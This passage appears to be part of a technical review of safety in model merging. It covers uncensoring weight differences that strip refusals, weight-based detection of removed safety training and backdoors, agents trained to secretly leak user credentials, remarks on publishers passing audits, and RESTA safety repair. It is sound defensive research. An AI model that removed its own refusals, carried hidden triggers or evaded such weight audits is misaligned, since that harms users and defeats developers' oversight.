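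The control was not perfectly matched because the maths difference came from a LoRA adapter and the other from an uncensored checkpoint, so they may have differed in size as well as content. A random difference of the same size, like the one in the GPT-2 toxicity experiment, would test whether the amount of change alone was enough. Both merges also need the same scaling coefficient, since the chat vector study got very different results at half and full strength.

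The testing conditions have to match as well, because a model tested in the wrong conversation format might appear to have lost its refusals when it had only failed to process the prompt as a user's question. Ma and colleagues kept the system prompt, the conversation format and the method of choosing each next word the same for every merge.

### Mixing chat and pre-trained weights

Hu and colleagues instead merged models to reduce the overconfidence that chat training tends to cause. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after chat training, without a matching rise in accuracy. Mixing some pre-trained weights back in reduced this overconfidence, and some mixtures were also more accurate than either the pre-trained or the chat model.

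The pre-trained weights had not had the full safety training, so the researchers ran two safety tests on mixtures made from Gemma 3 12B and from Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, so a higher score means more hazardous knowledge. The table also includes Gemma's IFEval scores from the same study.

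| Share of chat weights | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, IFEval | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Half | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Nine tenths | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| All (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The ToxiGen scores fell sharply once the mixture included a tenth of pre-trained weights, but the WMDP scores barely changed. Qwen's mixtures all scored between 60.7% and 62.5%, and Gemma's pre-trained and chat versions differed by only 0.2 points.

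Chat training had therefore left the hazardous knowledge in place while greatly changing how the models handled hateful text. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. A multiple-choice test like WMDP can detect knowledge that a model would refuse to explain in conversation, because the model only has to choose an option, so removing refusals would hardly change its score.

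But neither test measures refusal. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but the software they used normally runs it as a classification task, in which the model labels statements as hateful or not. That would explain why Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 at every step from the pre-trained model to the halfway mixture, since a model that always gives the same label gets a constant score. The fall on ToxiGen is a reason to test refusal in these mixtures, but it isn't a substitute for doing so.

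### Whether the pre-trained model sets a floor

Hu and colleagues argue that this kind of merging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the pre-trained model. They call that model the safety floor and argue that any mixture of the two models must be at least as safe.

The paper's own figures don't quite show that every mixture is at least as safe as its pre-trained parent. All nine Qwen mixtures scored lower on ToxiGen than the pre-trained Qwen, and 15 of the 18 mixtures scored higher on WMDP than their pre-trained parent, though the gaps are under three points and may be noise.

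The larger problem is that the argument treats safety as one quantity. To do harm, a model has to attempt a harmful request and also give an answer that helps. Write $a$ for the share of harmful requests that it attempts and $u$ for the share of attempts that would really help someone. The share of requests that get a useful harmful answer is then

$$h = a \times u$$

Suppose a pre-trained model attempts 90% of harmful requests but only 20% of its attempts are useful, so it gives useful answers to 18% of harmful requests. The chat model attempts 5%, and 80% of its attempts are useful, for a total of 4%. If both rates change evenly between the two models, the halfway mixture attempts 47.5% and half of its attempts are useful, for a total of about 24%, which is worse than either parent model. An uncensored chat model that attempts 90% and is useful in 80% of its attempts reaches 72%.

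These numbers are invented, but measured results show the same pattern. Pre-trained Gemma scored 19.4% for following instructions, while the mixture with nine tenths chat weights scored 76.2%. On hard competition maths, the pre-trained model scored 16.3% and the mixture 55.1%. Separately, Ma and colleagues removed the part of Qwen2.5 7B's weights most closely tied to refusal. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 20% to 64%, while its score fell only from 80% to 79% on school maths and from 74% to 73% on general knowledge. Pre-trained models mostly lack this combination of willingness and ability.

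The floor argument has some force. Pre-trained models are not harmless, as Ponkshe and colleagues' scores for Llama 2 7B showed, and someone with enough skill can teach one to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. A ready-made uncensored chat model saves that person work but may not let them do anything new. People without that skill do gain new abilities from it, and the argument fails altogether when the developer has not published the pre-trained checkpoint. Hu and colleagues urge people to test any such mixture thoroughly for safety before using it.

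### What merges inherit

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that standard merging methods could pass one model's misalignment on to the merged model. They merged models with different skills and used Llama Guard to classify the answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts. To prevent this, they included artificially generated safety examples in the data used to tune each merge.

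In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found almost no such loss when they tested merges on plainly worded harmful requests. They fine-tuned six aligned chat models, including Llama 2 7B and 13B, separately on each of five harmless datasets covering general instructions, coding and maths. They then merged each model's five versions in all ten possible pairs. The Llama 2 merges had a harmful-answer rate of zero. The average rates for the other four models ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, which probably means 1% to 4%.

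Differences in the models being merged explain most of this. Every model in the later study descended from an aligned checkpoint, and none had been trained on harmful answers. Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusal, but it had done so very little in these models, so merging them caused almost no further loss. Hammoud and colleagues had warned about merges that included a misaligned model. Ma and colleagues produced both results with one procedure on Llama and Qwen, where the weight difference from harmless fine-tuning did no damage and the one from an uncensored model did a great deal.

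A low rate on plain requests is also only partial evidence of safety, since both recent studies found that deliberate attacks succeeded much more often on some merges.

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites Hammoud and colleagues for the claim that merging individually safe models can produce highly misaligned ones. That claim appears to conflict with the subtitle of Hammoud and colleagues' paper, and with the next sentence in Roy and colleagues' own paper, which attributes the problem to a single misaligned model. Choudhary and colleagues and Zhe and colleagues both describe Hammoud and colleagues' experiment as including a misaligned model. An assessor should not cite that experiment as evidence that safe models become dangerous when merged.

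Roy and colleagues propose a merging method, AlignMerge, that tries to keep the result near an aligned model in the ways that matter for safety. It minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{geo}} + \lambda_{\text{align}}L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{bud}}L_{\text{bud}}$$

The first term grows as the merged model moves away from the specialist models, so it preserves their skills. The second penalises movement in directions that the model's alignment is sensitive to. In the paper's small example, a step in a sensitive direction is penalised nine times as much as an equal step in another direction. The third term applies when an alignment score falls below a chosen minimum.

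In tests on five model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, the method reportedly produced better alignment than four other merging methods without a loss of usefulness. Part of this improvement is expected, because the method optimises the same score used to measure alignment. That score, the Alignment Quality Index, measures how clearly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe prompts. The lower toxicity and the better ratings from a model judge are more independent evidence. The method is meant for people who want to keep a model safe, so it offers no protection against someone who adds an uncensoring difference on purpose.

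One bad model doesn't necessarily dominate a merge, because the size of each difference also matters. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the refusal difference was four to five times as large as the harm-grading difference in every layer, and the two were almost at right angles. The plain average kept most of the refusal and little of the grading. When the researchers retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples, which made the two differences more equal in size, the average refused 58.8% of harmful requests instead of 81.1%. The retrained model was also weaker at refusing on its own, so size may not be the only cause. Aligned weights can also pull a merge back towards safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* reports this effect when fine-tuned models are merged with their own starting points.

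### Legitimate reasons for reducing refusals

Some people reduce refusals to fix over-refusal, a common complaint, rather than to get harmful answers. A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, because it resembles a dangerous one. Training Gemma 3 1B to refuse raised its refusal rate by 59 percentage points on harmful requests, but also by 19 points on harmless ones, so that it refused more than a quarter of them.

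Testing can check fairly directly whether a difference only corrects over-refusal. If it does, the model should refuse fewer harmless requests while its rate of harmful answers stays about the same. The harmless set should include requests that sound dangerous, since ordinary questions would rarely expose over-refusal. The plain average in Choudhary and colleagues' study would not pass this test cleanly. Compared with the refusing model, it accepted 7 percentage points more of the harmless requests but refused 7 points fewer of the harmful ones. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) likewise reports that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between safety and over-refusal.

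Security research is another reason to remove safety training, and benchmarks are less useful for assessing it. Ma and colleagues needed public uncensored checkpoints to find which parts of the weights were tied to refusal, and then used what they found to design a defence. Other researchers make unsafe models to test judges or repair methods. These users want a high harmful-answer rate, so it can't distinguish them from someone with bad intentions. An assessor can check whether the model suits the stated research and whether a narrower change would do. For example, a security tester who needs help with software flaws doesn't need a model that also answers questions about poisons. Separate harmful-answer rates for each subject would show whether the file produces such a model.

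## Detecting removed safety training from the weights

Merging an uncensoring difference into a checkpoint leaves no separate file to inspect, but an assessor may still be able to find the change in the weights without asking the model harmful questions. How much they can find depends on whether they have the difference or adapter itself, a full checkpoint and its base, or a full checkpoint with an unknown base. The base is the checkpoint the maker started from, which for an uncensored model is usually the aligned checkpoint, not the pre-trained one.

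### What an assessor can compute

Someone who has the weight difference can directly measure its size and split it into directions. If it is stored as an adapter, they first multiply each pair of thin matrices. They still need the base model to find out which inputs activate those directions.

A full checkpoint takes one more step. If a maker added a difference $\tau$ to a base $\theta_b$ with coefficient $\lambda$, subtracting the base gives it back:

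$$(\theta_b + \lambda\tau) - \theta_b = \lambda\tau$$

Anyone who has the base model can subtract its weights from a full checkpoint and recover the total change exactly, apart from rounding, whether it came from a merged adapter, a full difference or further training. But if the maker also fine-tuned the model for a legitimate purpose, by $\delta$, the assessor gets $\lambda\tau + \delta$ and cannot separate the two changes from the sum alone. Rounding can also hide the change if the publisher offers only a heavily compressed model. A four-bit format allows just 16 values for each weight, and fine-tuning usually moves a weight by much less than the gap between neighbouring values.

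Subtracting the wrong checkpoint adds unrelated changes to the weight difference. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, compared an uncensored Qwen3 chat model with its pre-trained ancestor instead of its aligned one. The leading direction's average share of the squared size of the change fell from 100% to 77% because the difference now included chat training, but that was still high enough for detection. The assessor should download the base from its original developer, since an altered base would make the comparison unreliable.

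The other files need checking as well. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) hashed every file of two aligned checkpoints and their uncensored versions, giving each file a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The uncensored Gemma model came with an older chat template, the file that lays out a conversation before the model reads it, and this template mishandled some structured input. The study discarded its results for that model and repeated the tests with the original template. Without the hashes, the template's effect could have been mistaken for an effect of the weights.

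If the base model is unknown, the assessor can try likely candidates, using the configuration file to rule out models of a different shape. Subtracting a true ancestor should leave a much smaller difference than subtracting a separately trained model, whose neurons are in a different order. Hurtado also mentions work that uses refusal directions to trace a model's lineage.

### Watch the Weights

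Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned the subtraction into a monitoring method. In every layer they subtract two matrices, the last one of the attention part and the last one of the feed-forward part. These two write the layer's results into the activations that later layers read. Singular value decomposition, the method behind extracted adapters, then shows what the change does to an input $a$:

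$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}a)\,u_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction in which the layer pushes its output when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the push. The researchers keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model.

Next they run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and the model's activation at any token. If a similarity in a later conversation falls outside its range, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range. They can do this without guessing beforehand what the model learned from fine-tuning.

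The number of false alarms has a simple limit. Suppose the monitor has seen $n-1$ ordinary conversations and receives another of the same kind. The chance that this one sets a new record high in a given direction is about 1 in $n$, and the chance of a record low is the same. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For 1,280 directions and a million conversations, that is 0.26%.

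Most of the test models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. These models normally refused harmful requests but complied when the trigger was present. Three other models had gone through unlearning, training meant to erase knowledge or block harmful output. The table shows how often the monitor flagged the inputs it should have flagged, which were prompts with the trigger for the backdoored models and questions about the unlearned subject for the other three.

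| How the model was changed | Target inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adapter, four kinds of backdoor | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Trained adapter, a fifth kind | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of backdoor | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
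| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Training to block harmful output | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, but that range leaves out the adapter that scored 66.7%. They think its trigger words were too common in the ordinary conversations, and a rerun with different trigger words did much better.

The last two rows cover models that were made safer, so their weight differences are close to an uncensoring difference with the sign reversed. They suggest that a change to safety training often leaves directions that harmful requests activate, but the 36.2% result shows that a monitor can miss most of those requests. The monitor also flags individual inputs, while an assessor has to reach a conclusion about the model. If the ordinary conversations include harmful requests that an uncensored model answers, the monitor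 will treat the resulting activations as normal.

A second use of the method suits an assessor better. The researchers ran a million conversations through three chat models and collected the conversations that activated each direction most and least. A language model then described what those conversations had in common. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.6% for OLMo 7B. Refusal training therefore left recognisable directions among the strongest in these chat models. Someone examining a suspected uncensored checkpoint could look for similar directions if the conversations include requests that a model would normally refuse.

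Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights themselves, without subtracting the base model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An assessor who cannot identify the base model should therefore rely mainly on behavioural tests.

### A test on real uncensored checkpoints

The most direct evidence comes from Hurtado, who compared 57 public uncensored checkpoints with 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and chat models. The uncensored checkpoints came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. Most public uncensored checkpoints are made by editing the weights to suppress a refusal direction. The study combined two measurements, each comparing a checkpoint with a trusted base model.

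One is the concentration of the weight change. For each of the same kinds of matrix that Zhong and Raghunathan used, taken from the middle layers, it is the share of the squared size in the strongest direction:

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

averaged over the matrices. With singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the share is 9/15, or 60%. Removing a single direction from a matrix changes it by a rank-one matrix, which gives a share of 100%.

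The other measurement requires running the model. Harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations, and the average difference between them in the base model defines a refusal direction. The assessor measures the gap between the two sets of activations along that direction in the suspect model and divides it by the same gap in the base model. The ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as refusal disappears.

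Hurtado put the two measurements on a common scale and added them. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen uncensored checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). It also gives the results when the threshold was set using only other model families, as it would be for a newly released family.

| Measurement | AUROC | Uncensored checkpoints detected, unseen family | False alarms, unseen family |
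|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Concentration of the weight change | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The two measurements fail on different models. The activation gap follows only one direction, so it can miss edits that remove refusal along several. It can also miss refusals in reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the gap is measured. In both cases, the weight change was still concentrated. Concentration also stayed high in six Qwen models that became uncensored during ordinary full fine-tuning. Harmless edits can also be concentrated, and the activation gap helps avoid false alarms in those cases.

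The figures only partly support Hurtado's claim that the activation gap succeeds on unseen families because it compares each checkpoint with a base model. An earlier activation test detected 35% of the uncensored checkpoints without a base and 42% with one, so most of the rise to the activation gap's 83% came from measuring something different.

A false-alarm rate of 11% is high for a site that hosts many models. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are uncensored. The test would flag about 90 of them and about 1,090 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in twelve would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to a review, not to rejection. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 3% to 22%.

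### Removal and strengthening look alike

Concentration does not show whether someone removed refusal or strengthened it. Changing the sign of a difference reverses its intended effect but leaves every singular value the same:

$$-\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(-u_i)\,v_i^{\top}$$

An uncensoring difference and a safety vector that exactly reverses it therefore have the same size and concentration. Hurtado acknowledges this and notes that the harmless group contained no models with strengthened refusals, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher. Telling the two apart requires a measurement that keeps the sign, such as the activation gap or a comparison with a direction whose meaning is known.

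### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025) describe one way to make such a direction in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tune the same starting model twice on a narrow set of examples, once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite, and subtract one result from the other. Both runs also teach things that have nothing to do with the behaviour, such as the format and length of the answers. If $s$ stands for this shared part, and $b_+$ and $b_-$ for the parts that differ, then

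$$w = (\theta_0 + s + b_+) - (\theta_0 + s + b_-) = b_+ - b_-$$

Real training runs do not split this cleanly, so the shared part cancels only approximately. But $w$ should still contain less irrelevant material than an ordinary task vector, which keeps all of $s$.

To check a new model, an assessor computes its weight difference $\tau$ and compares it with $w$:

$$\cos(\tau, w) = \frac{\tau\cdot w}{\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

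Reversing $\tau$ changes the sign of the result. If $w$ points from refusing towards complying, a positive value suggests removed refusals and a negative one suggests strengthened refusals.

Fierro and Roger tested detection on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They built an "evil" direction and compared it with the weight changes from misaligning datasets and harmless control datasets. Cosine similarity with this direction distinguished the misaligning datasets from the controls, apart from a few odd cases. The comparison required no examples of the model misbehaving, so it could help detect rare behaviour that tests miss. Fierro and Roger call this preliminary evidence. They doubt how useful a single, possibly unreliable number would be, and they warn that the direction may capture only the kinds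 of misalignment that people already recognise.

In their refusal experiments, adding a contrastive direction to the weights partly restored the refusals that fine-tuning had removed and kept the gains from that fine-tuning. In one test, they trained a model never to refuse school maths questions, then gave it harmful questions worded like maths problems. Weight steering brought refusals back, while steering the activations with the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the training also worked surprisingly well. These results suggest that a refusal direction in the weights generalises beyond the examples used to make it. Using such a direction to recognise an uncensored checkpoint is a reasonable extrapolation from the two sets of experiments, but neither set tested it.

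### Why a harmless control is needed

Every fine-tuned model's weights differ from its base model's, so a difference is not suspicious in itself. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference comes from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, to secretly leak the user's credentials after a certain date. They also trained a harmless version of each agent using the same method, but without the half of the data that taught the leak.

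They measured drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For one weight matrix, let $F(x)$ be the share of its entries that are at most $x$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two models' shares:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{tuned}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x)\right|$$

The table gives the largest value for any matrix in each model.

| Base model | Harmless fine-tune | Backdoored fine-tune | Ratio |
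|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

At both sizes, the backdoored model drifted further than the harmless one, including when the researchers compared them after the same number of training steps. But the harmless 8B model drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no single threshold could separate harmful models from harmless ones. Drift is informative only when compared with that of a control made from the same base model.

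The control also takes the most work, because the assessor has to know the suspect model's training recipe and repeat it with harmless data. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how closely the two recipes have to match. They think model hubs could produce such a control but ordinary users could not. The statistic compares the overall spread of values and ignores which weights changed, so even with a good control it can show that a model changed an unusual amount, but not what the change does.

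Measures based on directions also need controls. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly a weight change acted on it. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal came from the base model rather than from what either fine-tune had learned. Khilar then compared each token's score with its average over a few harmless fine-tunes. The method found nothing without this correction, but with it the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

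The same problem appears with refusals in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which compares model-diffing methods, or ways of finding what changed between two models. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and made an ordinary and a harder-to-find version of each, giving 12 settings. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and the researchers checked how high it placed words that described the hidden behaviour.

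The best method took the leading directions of the weight difference, as in *Watch the Weights*, estimated how each would affect the model's final output, and listed the words each direction made more likely. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word for the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of about 72,000. This score is useful for comparing methods but not for detecting hidden behaviour, because the researchers had to know the right words beforehand.

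One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the detection methods were meant to find refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The best method ranked a refusal word first when the researchers trained the ordinary version of this backdoor with an adapter, and seventh when they used full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, a method that compared activations on ordinary text ranked no refusal word higher than 1,540th, probably because such text rarely calls for a refusal.

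The researchers trained the harmless control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, but always with refusals as the answers to harmful requests. Refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model when both were trained with an adapter, and the gap was small after full fine-tuning. Comparing the backdoored model only with the base model would therefore have looked like a successful detection, even though the words showed only that training had affected refusal, not whether it had strengthened or weakened it.

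These three studies concern backdoors, so applying them to removed refusals is an inference. Uncensoring affects every harmful request, which might make it easier to find than a behaviour tied to one trigger, but it might also be a smaller change than teaching a model something new. Hurtado's results make detection plausible either way, although they depend on which harmless models the study included. A good control for a suspected uncensored checkpoint would be a harmless fine-tune of the same aligned checkpoint, with a similar amount and type of training. A second control with strengthened refusals would show whether the test can tell removed refusals from strengthened ones.

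### Detectors for adapters

Adapters are easy to collect in large numbers, so researchers can train a classifier to recognise bad ones. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on the weights of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters. The classifier does not run the language model, so it needs no test prompts. Its accuracy was close to 100% in most cases, and it also worked on adapters with attack types, adapter methods and ranks missing from its training data.

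Later detectors reach similar results with less machinery. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of harmless and backdoored adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using the singular values and geometry of the updates. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple measures of size were enough for rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5 1.5B. One such measure is

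$$\frac{\lVert BA\rVert_F}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

for an $m$ by $n$ matrix, which is the typical size of an entry in the update.

The size of an update is unreliable evidence on its own, because a higher learning rate or longer training also makes an update larger. The results may also not hold for bigger models. Khilar cites work in which the AUROC of adapter detection fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, and the thresholds for one model size did not work for the other.

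A detector for backdoors may also fail to recognise an uncensoring adapter. A classifier like PEFTGuard would need a new collection of uncensoring adapters and harmless ones, preferably including some that reduce over-refusal or strengthen safety. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) studies harmful compliance, which is closer to this problem.

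Work on image generators suggests that the directions in an adapter can reveal its subject, as well as whether it is unusual. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) screens for adapters trained to produce child sexual abuse material by examining the leading singular direction. That direction persisted when the size of the update changed or its weights had lower precision. The screening needs no prompts or generated images, so moderators do not have to produce or view illegal material. Weight checks for uncensored language models similarly require few or no harmful answers, though the benefit is smaller.

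### Which form is easiest to check

The earlier distinction between full differences, extracted adapters and trained adapters affects the work involved more than the chance of success.

| Form | Advantage for the assessor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adapter | Small file with few directions, and the most research on detection | Existing detectors mostly target backdoors |
| Extracted adapter | Contains the strongest directions of the original difference | Thresholds for other forms may not apply |
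| Full difference | Contains the whole change | Large matrices to decompose, and unrelated changes mixed in |
| Full checkpoint, base known | Gives the full difference after one subtraction | As above, and the base must be the right one |
| Full checkpoint, base unknown | None | Weight analysis is unreliable |

An extracted adapter keeps the strongest directions unchanged, which are the ones the methods above examine. But removing the weaker directions raises its concentration score. In the example with singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1, a rank-two extraction raises the score from 60% to 9/13, or 69%. A threshold set on full differences would therefore flag some extracted adapters whose full differences it would not flag.

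Detectors built for trained adapters can also fail on extracted ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* lists the relative norm of the two thin matrices as a possible clue. If an extracted adapter's singular values are split equally between the two matrices, their norms are always equal, so comparing them doesn't help identify the adapter's behaviour. Measures of the product $BA$ avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the maker split it.

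There is only weak evidence that trained adapters are much easier to check than full differences, even though all of their change lies in a few directions. Zhong and Raghunathan had near-perfect results with both, and their worst backdoor result came from an adapter. In the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, refusal words ranked slightly higher with an adapter, but the backdoored model was also harder to distinguish from the control. The right base model and a suitable control probably matter more than whether the file holds an adapter or a full difference.

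### Weight checks and behavioural tests

A weight check covers the whole file and doesn't depend on choosing the right test prompts, but it cannot measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Behavioural tests measure this only for the requests they include. In the SilentCall experiment, ordinary safety and factuality benchmarks did not reliably separate the backdoored agents from the harmless ones, because the backdoored agents behaved normally whenever the trigger was absent. An uncensored checkpoint usually has no trigger, so testing it with a modest set of harmful requests will often reveal the missing safety training faster than any analysis of its weights.

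Disagreement between the weight test and the behavioural test helps narrow down the cause. If the weights show a concentrated change related to refusal but the model still refuses, someone may have strengthened its safety training, or the model may stop refusing only under conditions that the test did not include, such as another language or a trigger. The assessor should then widen the behavioural test before drawing a conclusion. If the model answers harmful requests but its weights match the base exactly, the cause may be the chat template, the system prompt or a separate adapter on the server, or the aligned model may have refused poorly from the beginning, as Mistral 7B did.

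A publisher who knows how an audit works may be able to make a model that passes it, so passing a weight check does not prove that a model's refusals are intact. Finding a suspicious change also does not identify which weights need repair. When Khilar restored every weight that the detection method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

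## Restoring safety by adding a difference back

A developer can try to repair a model by adding a safety vector to all its weights, without knowing which ones caused the problem. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced a simple version of this method, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). It is intended for people who fine-tune an aligned checkpoint for a harmless purpose, such as maths, and find that the model refuses less afterwards.

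### How RESTA works

Write $\theta_A$ for the aligned checkpoint, $\delta_{\text{task}}$ for the change the developer wanted and $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ for the safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that fine-tuning also subtracts some unknown amount $\lambda$ of the safety vector:

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_A + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures the damage, and the scaling coefficient of the repair is $\gamma$. Adding $\gamma$ times the safety vector gives

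$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_A + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

The remaining error is $(\lambda-\gamma)$ times the vector. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, a sixth of the damage remains. If $\gamma$ is 1, the repair overshoots by 0.4 times the vector, and the model may start refusing harmless requests. Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, so the developer has to choose $\gamma$ by testing.

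The first equation assumes that all the damage lies along one known vector, and adding that vector cannot cancel damage in any other direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained the vector by comparing Llama 2 7B Chat with a deliberately unaligned copy of it. Comparing the chat model with a version from before alignment would have produced a vector with the same mixture problem as a chat vector.

The equation doesn't explain why training on maths should subtract any safety. One likely reason is that ordinary datasets contain only questions that get an answer, so each example makes the model slightly more likely to start answering at once. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, cite work suggesting that alignment is shallow and mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A small shift there could turn a refusal into an answer. They also cite evidence that guardrails weaken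 more when the fine-tuning data resembles the data used for alignment. The conflict between safety gradients and task gradients, described earlier, would also weaken safety. The developer may not notice the loss, because the training data contains no harmful requests that would reveal it.

### What RESTA restored

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and maths. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the model once by training an adapter and once by training all the weights. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to CATQA, the team's own set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the five datasets.

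| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Adapter tuning | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.18% | 2.18% |
| Fine-tuned | 33.57% | 22.16% |
| With DARE only | 31.50% | 22.02% |
| With the safety vector | 13.22% | 4.68% |
| With DARE and the safety vector | 12.17% | 4.34% |

Adding the safety vector undid about 65% of the damage from adapter tuning and 87% of the damage from full tuning. DARE, which randomly drops entries of the fine-tuning difference, had little effect alone, and combining it with the vector improved the repair of the adapters by about one point. The model with the code adapter remained the least safe, although its rate of unsafe responses fell from 46.4% to 20.9%, still nearly ten times the original rate.

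The adapters may have needed a stronger correction, since the study used the same $\gamma$ throughout. In a separate test on the Chinese adapter, raising $\gamma$ to 1 brought safety close to that of the original Llama 2, and the task score hardly changed.

Some of CATQA's questions were used to make the safety vector, so it is not an independent test. The repair also worked on three older sets of harmful questions that were not used to make the vector. Averaged over these sets, the rate fell from 18.6% to 6.2% for adapters and from 10.9% to 2.0% for full tuning. The full-tuning figures are recalculated from the results for each dataset, because four of the averages printed in the paper are too low.

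Adding the difference back lowered task scores slightly, by an average of 2.4% in relative terms for adapters and 0.5% for full tuning. The largest drop was on the HumanEval coding test, where the score fell from 15.85% to 14.63%, or two fewer problems solved out of 164.

Safety was harder to restore in other languages. The original model already answered 10.2% of the CATQA questions harmfully in Vietnamese and 15.3% in Chinese. For models tuned with adapters on Chinese and English instructions, adding the difference back cut the average rate of harmful answers from 53.6% to 27.4% in Vietnamese and from 55.1% to 37.8% in Chinese. With full tuning, the rate fell from 45.5% to 24.1% in Vietnamese. The repaired figures for full tuning in Chinese are identical to those for adapters in Vietnamese, which is probably a copying error, so they are best ignored.

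All of these models came from the same aligned checkpoint that supplied the vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they did not test larger models, such as Llama 2 70B, or transfer to other language models.

### Adding only part of the vector

A whole safety vector contains other changes too, and *LSSF* tries to leave them out. It runs harmful requests with refusals as answers through the aligned model and finds the main directions of each layer's output. If the columns of $U$ are the directions it keeps, the repair adds

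$$U U^{\top}\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

with extra weight on the strongest directions. It keeps more directions in layers where the signal spreads out more.

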